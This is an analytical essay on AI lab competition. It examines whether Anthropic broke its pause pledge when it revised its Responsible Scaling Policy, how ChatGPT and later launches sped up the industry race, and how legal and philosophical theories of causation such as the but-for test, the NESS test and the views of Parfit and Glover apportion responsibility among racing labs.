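Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, added a statement that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the RSP did not require it. Anthropic correctly called this a clarification of something already true, since it did not need to promise anything to remain free to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases that Appendix A did not cover. It still included the sentence admitting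 that the feared situation had not yet arisen.

Another change affected when the remaining duties would apply. In version 3.4, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. The second condition requires progress at about double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Anthropic explained that it would not count a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. Under that definition, a lab could depend heavily on its own models to maintain the pace of progress and still have no duty to delay under the first two parts of the appendix.

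Some other revisions increased outside scrutiny. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced internal scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to show the full reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic attributed this change to the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth, and did not mention competitors.

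By autumn, Anthropic was talking more about slowing down. In September 2026 it promised to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company announced a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development. Amodei's November essay described several steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

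Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standards it required before training. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

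These delays count against a simple version of Anthropic's February argument, because the company did slow down alone, at what Amodei called a considerable cost, while its rivals were close behind. They count less against the argument Anthropic actually made, because a lab may be able to delay for six weeks at a time of its choosing and still be unable to sustain an open-ended pause until a safeguard exists. Anthropic was also free to choose how long to delay, so it did not take on a new duty by delaying.

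Amodei's essay contains something like a new pledge. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He then said in parentheses that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He attached no condition about competitors. On its face, this is broader than anything in Appendix A, but it would be much harder to trigger than the old pledge, because the company's leaders would have to conclude that the whole project was unsafe, while under the 2023 RSP a missing safeguard for one model was enough.

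In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the promise about evaluators but says that the labs have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property.

### A broken promise or a revised document?

Anthropic says it always intended the RSP to be a "living document" that it would revise as it learned more. On this view, it changed the policy openly, following the policy's own procedure, before the old terms required it to do anything it was unwilling to. The critics say it made a promise, took credit for it, and withdrew it when keeping it began to look burdensome.

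Anthropic's earlier revisions help its case up to a point. It had changed the policy in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. In 2024 it allowed itself six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anyone who read these updates knew that Anthropic could rewrite the terms and sometimes loosened them.

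But those revisions changed how Anthropic would measure danger and what counted as adequate protection. They kept the commitment not to go ahead without adequate protection, and Anthropic's summary of the 2024 version said it was "maintaining our commitment" on this point. "Living document" more naturally describes a policy whose details change while its purpose stays the same than one that drops the commitment those details were meant to serve.

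Anthropic had also treated the text as binding on itself. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several failures to meet the "full letter of its requirements", including one as minor as finishing a round of tests three days late. A company can be bound by its policy and still have the right to amend it, just as members of a club must follow its rules but can change them properly without committing a breach. But club members vote on the rules that bind them, whereas Anthropic addressed its policy to the public, which had no vote. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

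Much therefore depends on what Anthropic led people to expect. Williams and Freund note that people disagree about this. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said the biggest change was a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others say the commitment was stronger than that. The 2025 wording supports them, since "a public commitment not to train or deploy" is about as explicit as a company could be. The competitor clause in the same policy supports Karnofsky, but it was near the back of the document, and most people who heard about the pledge would never have read it.

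Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more favourable as they studied it. They compare three courses open to Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which it believed would lose it its influence. It could have kept the pledge and relied on the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. It could also have dropped the pledge and explained why, which they think was best. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw less to lose in dropping the pledge than others did.

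Their comparison is persuasive about honesty, since a company that knows it won't keep a promise should say so early, while other people can still adjust their plans. It is less persuasive as a defence against the charge of breaking a promise, because giving notice doesn't fulfil the promise. Williams and Freund acknowledge a related problem, that other labs modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now use its explanation to weaken their own. They also point out that if the obstacle is a collective action problem, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

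The dispute was still going in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed reasons to doubt Anthropic. One was that version 3.0 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Another was a remark he attributed to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the release of the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

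Those decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't resolve the complaint of someone who relied on the pledge itself. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to name that practice to the companies they turned down. A researcher who took a job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause was responding to the pledge as the company hoped people would.

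## How far did ChatGPT and later launches intensify the race?

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 made Google and Meta hurry, and it probably drew much more money into AI. The evidence that it sped up technical progress is weaker. The labs had been competing for years by then, and OpenAI was already preparing its next model, GPT-4.

Product releases, investment and technical progress can each speed up without the others, so each needs separate evidence. A company can rush out a chatbot that its researchers built a year earlier, and investors can fund research that produces no advances.

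### A rivalry older than ChatGPT

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they distrusted DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought the year before. Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023) describes how the men who said they feared AI most were among the keenest to build it, because each group trusted only itself to do so safely. Their quarrels led to new labs that competed with the existing ones. This happened again in 2021, when a group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic.

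OpenAI had already prompted some rivals to react in June 2020, when it offered other companies access to GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes the shock at Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 was based on. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. DeepMind put more resources into language models. Researchers at Meta asked for similar support, but their managers weren't interested. Chinese companies treated large models as one research project among many.

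Hao reports that Google's leaders did not adopt Dean's plan until after ChatGPT. On her account, many researchers had wanted to race since GPT-3, but the executives who controlled the budgets were not persuaded until ChatGPT.

Google and Meta both had chatbots before ChatGPT. Meta released BlenderBot three months earlier, and Google let consumers try a limited version of its LaMDA model that August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, saying BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than its rivals'. According to Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023), Google's internal progress had matched or exceeded OpenAI's.

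Google had several reasons for holding back. Fortune (2023) quotes Sloan, a writer familiar with one of Google's experimental writing tools, who believed the company was being "thoughtful and cautious". But people inside Google told The Philadelphia Inquirer that fear of bad publicity kept new technology from becoming products. A chatbot that gave a single answer would also have left less room for advertisements and might have made Google liable for harmful mistakes. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethics team until the company fired her, thought Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. If she is right, ChatGPT supplied that reason, and the caution Google set aside was only partly about safety.

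### Did OpenAI launch because it feared a rival?

*How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that in mid-November 2022 an executive told OpenAI's staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some of them, because the company had spent the year working towards GPT-4. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, the programmer Willison took Roose's article to mean that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies.

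That fear was reasonable. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring, and Google was testing LaMDA. If the fear did prompt the launch, ChatGPT was partly a response to a race OpenAI was already in, though it could still have made that race much worse. OpenAI would also have been acting on a threat that had not yet arrived, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026.

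OpenAI's staff did not expect the response to ChatGPT. According to a passage from *The Atlantic* reproduced in Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Some who did notice bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. The bets were about users rather than rivals, but a company that expected so few users is unlikely to have expected Google to treat ChatGPT as an emergency.

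ChatGPT's launch showed rivals how many people wanted the technology. They learned little about what it could do, because OpenAI's business customers were already using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The earlier release of BlenderBot had not shown such demand, so releasing a chatbot does not by itself explain why the race intensified after ChatGPT.

### What Google, Meta and Microsoft did

Google responded to ChatGPT with what *The New York Times* called a "code red". The company also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing harm from new AI products. Meta employees wrote memos urging the company to speed up its approvals. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* based its account of the pressure on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees.

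This is good evidence of a race because it connects the launch to pressure for shorter safety reviews. It does not show how much safety Google gave up. A company can shorten a review by removing delays rather than tests, and a spokeswoman said Google was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was safe.

On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that a small group of "trusted testers" would get access first and the public within weeks. Google was hurrying to release technology it already had, since Bard ran on its LaMDA language model. Some Google staff thought the announcement was hasty, and the company's shares soon lost about $100 billion in value.

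Google opened Bard to the public in March. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* cites this as an example of how ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". The word "probably" seems too cautious for Google, though it is fair for the industry as a whole.

Microsoft added to the pressure. In January it was working to put OpenAI's technology into its office software, and in February it launched a version of its Bing search engine that used the technology. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, said the company helped OpenAI build extra safety measures into the tools it used. In March, OpenAI announced GPT-4, and two days later Microsoft announced AI features for Word, Excel and Outlook, which BuzzFeed News compared to a similar offering from Google. Google was therefore reacting to a large company with its own search engine as well as to a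 popular chatbot, and it is hard to say how strongly it would have reacted to OpenAI alone.

Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* adds that he thought Google had more reputation to lose than OpenAI, and was excited by the launch because "the window had shifted".

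Pichai has an interest in giving this answer, since it makes Google look less like a company surprised by a start-up. But Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had left Google after claiming that LaMDA was sentient, had little reason to protect its image, and he also said that Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. If both men are right, ChatGPT changed the release date of Google's first chatbot by months at most.

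Even a few months could matter for safety. Pichai said the chatbot wasn't ready in November, yet Google announced it in February. Either its engineers fixed the problems very quickly or its managers became more willing to accept them. Pichai's remark about the window shifting suggests the managers became more willing, because it implies that the public would now tolerate something it would not have tolerated before. Google's later products also had serious faults. Goldman recalls that its AI search summaries told users to eat glue and rocks.

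Google's changes also went beyond launching products early. It merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and Axios reports that Google turned DeepMind from a research organisation into one focused on products. Without ChatGPT, a chatbot released a few months later might eventually have led to the same merger, but only if it had been as popular.

### Investment before and after November 2022

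Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and a reported $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. The tenfold increase is weaker evidence than it looks that ChatGPT intensified the race, because Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner and companies usually take months to negotiate deals of that size.

Hao, whose reporting covers more of the industry, concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put enormous sums into larger models until after ChatGPT. A Chinese researcher told her that nobody in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for. Chinese companies and investors began paying for giant models once ChatGPT had shown that such models might earn the money back.

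Anthropic was soon raising money on a similar scale. In April 2023 *TechCrunch* published details of its pitch to investors. Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day, and said it would need to spend a billion dollars over 18 months.

Some of this money might have come anyway. Before ChatGPT appeared, researchers had been leaving Google to found or join companies such as Character.AI, Adept and Inflection, and image generators such as DALL-E 2 had attracted wide attention. But a general technology boom does not explain the change, because technology shares were falling that winter and Google laid off 12,000 people in January while promising to focus on its highest priorities, including AI.

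ChatGPT probably caused a large part of the increase in 2023, although another popular product might have had the same effect a year or two later. This complicates OpenAI's later argument that other companies' spending showed how much its mission would cost, because ChatGPT's launch had probably helped start that spending.

### Did the technology advance faster?

OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release since early August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. GPT-4, the most prominent technical advance of spring 2023, therefore did not result from the rush that followed ChatGPT.

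The rush could have affected later models, but only after a delay, because companies had to raise money, buy chips and build data centres before they could train much larger systems. If ChatGPT made capabilities improve faster, the change might not have appeared until 2024 or later. By then developers had also found better training methods, some of which they might have found without the extra money. An acceleration at that point would be consistent with a large effect from ChatGPT, but it could have other causes.

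Launches can also improve products directly, because users provide information that developers can't easily get in a laboratory. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who left Google and founded Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30 per cent the first time he used feedback from the company's users. But engagement is a poor measure of capability, because people may spend longer with a chatbot that is more entertaining.

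Competition may have slowed the spread of some ideas. Google published the transformer in 2017, and anyone, including OpenAI, could build on it. But when OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. This secrecy did not protect its lead for long. Quartz (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's performance by January 2025, and claimed to have trained its model for less than $6 million.

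### What OpenAI knew before it released GPT-4

OpenAI may not have foreseen the effect of ChatGPT, but it studied the likely effect of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and the work done to reduce them, describes the results. One of those risks was "acceleration risk", which covered racing that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and the faster arrival of more powerful AI.

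To estimate this risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its date, its publicity and the way OpenAI would sell access, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

OpenAI did not wait another six months. It had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly, it said, because of concern about acceleration. It said its deployment balanced reducing risk, enabling beneficial uses and learning from how people used the model. Those are reasons to launch at some point, but they don't explain why OpenAI launched in March despite the advice to wait until September.

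The forecasts are better evidence of what OpenAI knew than of what GPT-4 caused. OpenAI did not say how large a reduction the forecasters expected, and it called its method experimental. Nobody can check whether rivals would have behaved differently if GPT-4 had launched in September 2023 instead.

The forecasters' other suggestion was a quieter launch, but OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent releases that a quiet launch does little when a product offers new abilities in an accessible form. It did not name ChatGPT in that sentence, but no release fits the description better. OpenAI also expected GPT-4's main international effect to be greater demand for competing products in other countries. So by the time it released GPT-4, it knew that a popular model could encourage rivals at home and abroad, and that modest publicity would not prevent this.

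### Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back

Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT came out, but held it back until other public systems had nearly caught up.

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner compared Anthropic's delayed release with OpenAI's launches in *Decoding Intentions*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the paper, which is about "costly signals", statements or actions that can reveal a sender's intentions because the sender would lose something by abandoning them. Some of these signals have instalment costs, which the sender incurs later rather than at the start. The paper puts Anthropic's delay in this group because the company gave up revenue it might have earned from an early release.

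Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". They contrasted it with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a careful account of the model's risks. But ChatGPT had already prompted competitors to speed up or bypass their own reviews, and this overshadowed the card as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

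Toner's criticism is more notable because she sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the paper reportedly annoyed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. On the causal question, however, the paper mostly interprets events that journalists had already reported, such as Google's green lane. Its use of the word "appeared" is about as strong a claim as those reports support.

The effect of the delay is also uncertain. It postponed the arrival of a popular chatbot by at most about half a year, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and an early Claude might not have been as popular. Still, the delay shows that a lab could train a chatbot in 2022 and decide to wait, which makes it harder for OpenAI to say that it had no alternative to launching.

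### Anthropic at the frontier

Anthropic did not stay behind its rivals. *Artificial Guarantees*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, contrasts the idea that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art with its claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". Without a written promise, the contrast is more useful as evidence about the race than as an accusation of a broken promise. A company that advertises its model as better than its competitors' gives them a reason to respond, whatever it promised beforehand.

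In October 2024 Anthropic released an early system that could operate a web browser for its user. It worked poorly, but it was among the first of its kind from a major lab, and rivals could see where Anthropic thought the market was going. It's hard to tell how much any of these launches changed what rivals did, since OpenAI, Google and others were working on similar products.

The commercial pressure from Anthropic is easier to see by 2026. A Reuters report carried by Inside Retail describes OpenAI employees demoralised by Anthropic's rapid growth. Altman and his chief financial officer had argued over whether OpenAI could be ready to go public on a compressed timetable. This race for investors and prestige need not make a company test its models less, but it does give a company a reason to launch sooner, so that it can impress investors before a rival does.

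Anthropic held back again that year. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) reports that the company declined to release Claude Mythos Preview broadly, after saying the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations that included Amazon. About two months later, it added guardrails to Mythos and released the model to paying customers. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, mocks the speed of the reversal and notes that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the original warnings.

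Announcing what a model can do may intensify a race even if the lab holds the model back, because rivals learn that such a model is possible and may work harder to match it. The announcement can also encourage governments to take precautions. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk, said that Mythos had caused "a sea change in Washington on AI policy", culminating in an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary safety regime, though this is one observer's judgement.

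### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the field?

Some critics say Anthropic's share of the responsibility predates the company. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he, Jared Kaplan and other future Anthropic founders published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One critic says this paper drew attention, including from competitors, to the idea of scaling faster, and that the later paper on GPT-3 read like the start of a recipe for improving capabilities.

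According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei won the argument, and GPT-3 then led researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to ask for larger models of their own.

Amodei had not wanted OpenAI to release the results immediately. He planned to get ahead, then use the lead to make the models safe. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 anyway, and he reportedly felt that Altman had misled him. He is therefore less responsible for how OpenAI sold GPT-3 than for its existence. He might have predicted this problem, though, because a lead only provides time for safety work if the organisation holding it is willing to wait.

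Amodei and his colleagues also expected someone else to build such models soon if they did not. Hao's account of Google counts against this, at least for the short run. Google had the transformer, the computing power and a research chief who wanted a giant model, but its leaders still hesitated after GPT-3 showed what was possible. Their expectation is more plausible over a longer period, because researchers at several companies could see that larger models worked better.

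Another defence is that faster development reduced a "hardware overhang". If labs had developed AI slowly while chips kept improving, someone might later have scaled up very suddenly, leaving society little time to adapt. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, judged in hindsight that this effect was real, and guessed that it mattered more than all the extra work safety researchers could have done if progress had been slower. Critics answer that buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more, so the overhang grows back.

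Christiano concedes that the founders sped up the field but argues that this was for the best. Amodei's November 2026 essay defends Anthropic's later strategy in much the same way. The founders' influence on the field before 2021 is therefore not seriously disputed, but people disagree about how long others would have taken to do the same thing and whether the delay would have helped.

### Size, timing and confidence

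Estimates of the acceleration range from a few months to several years, partly because people are answering different questions. Pichai was imagining a world in which OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT but everything before November 2022 stayed the same. One of Anthropic's critics, who guesses that OpenAI brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years, was imagining a world without OpenAI. Both could be right, because the launch could have sped Google up by only a few months if OpenAI's earlier work had already pushed Google most of the way to a similar product.

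ChatGPT probably brought forward Google's first public chatbot by months. It probably brought forward the surge of investment by longer, perhaps a year or more, because Google's leaders had ignored GPT-3 for over two years and might have ignored a less popular chatbot too. The investment estimate is a judgement based on how a handful of companies behaved, and it is too high if a rival would have launched a successful chatbot in early 2023 without ChatGPT. The evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate of how far ChatGPT sped up technical progress.

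ChatGPT's contribution to the race has also changed over time. It was largest in the winter of 2022–23, when rivals cited ChatGPT as their reason for hurrying. Three years later, OpenAI was under pressure from a rival's launch. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Goldman reports that Altman then declared a "code red" of his own, delaying OpenAI's advertising plans to put more resources into ChatGPT. He promised staff a new reasoning model the following week.

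By the time Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, several companies had kept the race going through dozens of decisions. OpenAI had done more than any other lab to make the competition public and commercial. Anthropic had added to it with each model it advertised as the best available, and its founders had helped build the models that made ChatGPT possible. It is unclear whether the race of 2026 would have been noticeably less intense if either lab had held back.

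## Does it matter that rivals chose to race, or would have raced anyway?

A lab that helped start a race can argue that its rivals chose to join, or that they would have raced anyway. The first defence is weak if the lab's launch gave rivals a reason to hurry and the lab could have predicted their response. The second is better, but it excuses the lab at most for the period after a similar race would have begun without it, and it fails when several labs can all truthfully make the same claim.

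### When a rival's choice breaks the chain

*Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, explains that courts in English-speaking countries usually ask first whether someone's conduct contributed to an outcome at all, then whether it contributed in a way that the person should answer for. A lab that says its rivals decided freely is arguing about the second question. It can admit that its launch played a part and still say that the rivals' decision was what lawyers call a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act that breaks the chain of causation.

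Suppose a stabbing victim would survive if he reached hospital, but a bridge collapses under his ambulance and he drowns. He was in the ambulance because of the attacker, but a court would probably not hold the attacker responsible for the drowning. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in their 1959 book, also called *Causation in the Law*, explained such cases by arguing that people who ask for a cause want to know what departed from the normal course of events. That is why nobody explains an ordinary house fire by the oxygen in the room. When we trace the drowning back to its cause, we stop at the bridge collapse because it was abnormal and independent of the stabbing.

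Hart and Honoré's other principle, choice, is that when someone acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, we tend to trace the outcome back to that person and no further. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers compared both principles with recent psychology experiments and found good support for them. So most people would probably feel that Google's executives, not OpenAI's, decided how carefully Google would test its products.

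But a deliberate choice can still depend on what someone else did first. In *R v Pagett*, a 1983 English appeal, the defendant had held a girl in front of him as a shield while he shot at police officers, who shot back and killed her. According to tutor2u's *Case: R v Pagett (1983)*, another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed, and so independent of the accused's act that the law should treat it as the cause of death instead. The officers were responding to Pagett's shots, and he remained guilty of manslaughter.

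Executives facing a popular chatbot have far more freedom than police officers under fire. *Dorset Yacht*, a 1970 case that *Causation in the Law* also discusses, is closer to the labs' situation in this respect. Young offenders in the custody of a government department damaged some yachts. Nobody forced them to, but young offenders might well do such a thing, so their choice did not break the chain of causation between the department and the damage. The comparison with labs is still imperfect, because the department was supposed to be supervising the offenders, whereas a lab has no authority over its rivals.

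The entry also suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity. Google gave other companies an opportunity by publishing the transformer, whereas ChatGPT's popularity gave Google a reason to hurry. OpenAI does not seem to have expected this response, but forecasters had warned it about acceleration before it released GPT-4. The defence is therefore stronger for the launch of ChatGPT than for that of GPT-4.

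These rules are also hard to use in defense of a lab's excuse because courts developed them to decide who must pay for a harm or go to prison for it. It would be harsh to punish an attacker for a badly built bridge. But a lab that loses its plea of changed circumstances only has to keep its own promise, not pay for its rivals' haste, so the fact that its rivals chose freely is a weaker reason to excuse it.

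Blaming the rivals also doesn't necessarily reduce the lab's blame. A hired killer contributes as much to the death as he would have if nobody had paid him. Under the usual common-law rule, everyone who contributes substantially to a loss is liable for all of it. Google's executives can be fully responsible for shortening Google's reviews while OpenAI remains responsible for giving them a reason to.

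### Four labs when three would be enough

The defence that rivals would have raced anyway relies on the **but-for test**, under which conduct causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts routinely use this test, and it usually gives sensible results. If the same race would have started at the same time without a lab's launch, it seems odd to say that the launch caused it.

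The test goes wrong when there are more causes than the outcome needed. Two hunters, each unaware of the other, shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, so the test implies that neither hunter killed him. This is called overdetermination, and something similar can happen with labs.

Suppose four labs called Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm have each pledged to pause if safety research falls behind. They all rush out products in the same month. Any three of these launches would be enough to convince every developer that a pause is futile, but two would not. A year later safety research does fall behind, and all four labs refuse to pause.

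Ash says, correctly, that its launch made no difference, because the other three would have had the same effect. Birch, Cedar and Elm can each correctly say the same. On the but-for test, then, no single launch made a pause look futile, although a pause would not have looked futile if there had been no launches.

In 1985, the American law professor Richard Wright built on Hart and Honoré's work to propose a solution, the **NESS test** ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, conduct is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient to produce the outcome but would not have been sufficient without that conduct.

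The launches by Ash, Birch and Cedar were enough to make a pause look futile, even without Elm's. Without Ash's launch, the remaining two would not have been enough. Ash's launch was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, even though the other three labs' launches would have been enough without it. The same reasoning applies to each of the other labs, so this test counts all four launches as causes.

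In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) call Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work in the area. But his test may count too many things as causes. If a shopkeeper sells a gun to a murderer who could easily have got another, the test counts the sale as a cause of the death, although on an ordinary view the sale made no difference. It could also count a very small lab's launch as a cause of the race, if some combination of launches would have fallen just short of starting the race without it. Wright's test shows only that a lab contributed, so a judge applying the contribution test would still have to decide whether the contribution was substantial.

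The order of events matters too. If Elm had launched six months after the others, everyone would already have thought a pause was futile, so Elm could not have caused that belief. Elm could then truthfully say that the race would have happened without it, although it might have helped to keep the race going. The other three could not cite Elm in their defense, because on the invented numbers all three of their launches were needed.

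### What people do together

Philosophers have discussed the same problem without relying on the law. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that two people shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. He holds that an act harms someone only if the person would have been better off without it, so neither killer harms him. He still thinks both act wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

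This requires a way to decide who belongs to the group. The victim would have lived if both killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, here the two killers.

No single group of labs is the smallest whose restraint would have kept a pause from looking futile. Any two of the four could have held back, leaving only two launches, and each lab belongs to three of the six possible pairs. Parfit noticed this difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform to raise trapped miners in a lift, although the weight of four would be enough. In such cases he looked at what each person knew or had reason to believe. Someone who arrives knowing that four people are already on the platform has no reason to join them.

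Parfit later decided that he did not need to appeal to groups. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he argues that if neither killer knows about the other, we can blame each for trying to kill, without working out whose bullet caused the death. If people know that others are contributing to some damage, such as pollution that is harmful above a threshold, each should still hold back if doing so requires no sacrifice and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will too. If holding back does require a sacrifice, what each person should do depends on what the others are likely to do.

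On this later view, Ash can't defend its decision to launch by citing three launches it did not expect. If it had good reason to be certain of all three, it has a better defence. But whether Ash behaved badly is a separate question from whether it helped create the circumstances it now cites, and we can use the NESS test to answer the second question even if Ash is blameless.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

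Jonathan Glover discusses the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because another scientist would do it if he refused. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. But he thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find the argument hard to dismiss.

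Glover replies that even if someone else would do the job, the overall consequences may differ. A scientist who refuses on principle may influence colleagues and can look for more useful work. The candidate who would replace him probably has no such scruples and, if turned down, would only complain about the lack of openings. Glover concedes that these side effects will not always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The leading AI labs are more like Russell, because their rivals watch what they do.

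Glover singles out side effects that feed on themselves, which he calls spirals. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer people buy it. A race between labs can work the same way if each lab cites the others' shorter testing as a reason to shorten its own. It is therefore not enough for a lab to say that somebody else would have launched a chatbot, because a less popular chatbot, or one from a more cautious company, might have started a slower spiral or none.

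Some harms also come in degrees. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's plate of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each takes one bean from every plate instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no villager can notice what any one bandit took. In Glover's original words, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

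Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it. He does not apply this to elections, because the winner needs only to pass a fixed threshold, so one vote more or less usually changes nothing.

A lab is more like a bandit if its defence is that the race has made its pledge harder to keep, because difficulty comes in degrees and the lab's own launch probably added to it. It is more like a surplus voter if its defence is that a pause has become futile, because futility is closer to a threshold, which the other labs may have passed without it.

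However, Glover's equal fractions can mislead. Parfit supposes that one of the five people who could rescue the hundred miners could save ten other people instead. If we divide the credit equally, he should join the miners' rescue, because his share would be twenty lives. But the other four can save the miners without him, so if he joined them, the ten would die needlessly. Another problem with dividing blame for a race equally is that each lab's share would shrink whenever another lab joined.

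### A race brought forward by eighteen months

Sometimes a launch changes only when a race starts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab launches a popular product in month 0 and a race begins at once. If the lab had waited, a rival's product would have started a similar race in month 18.

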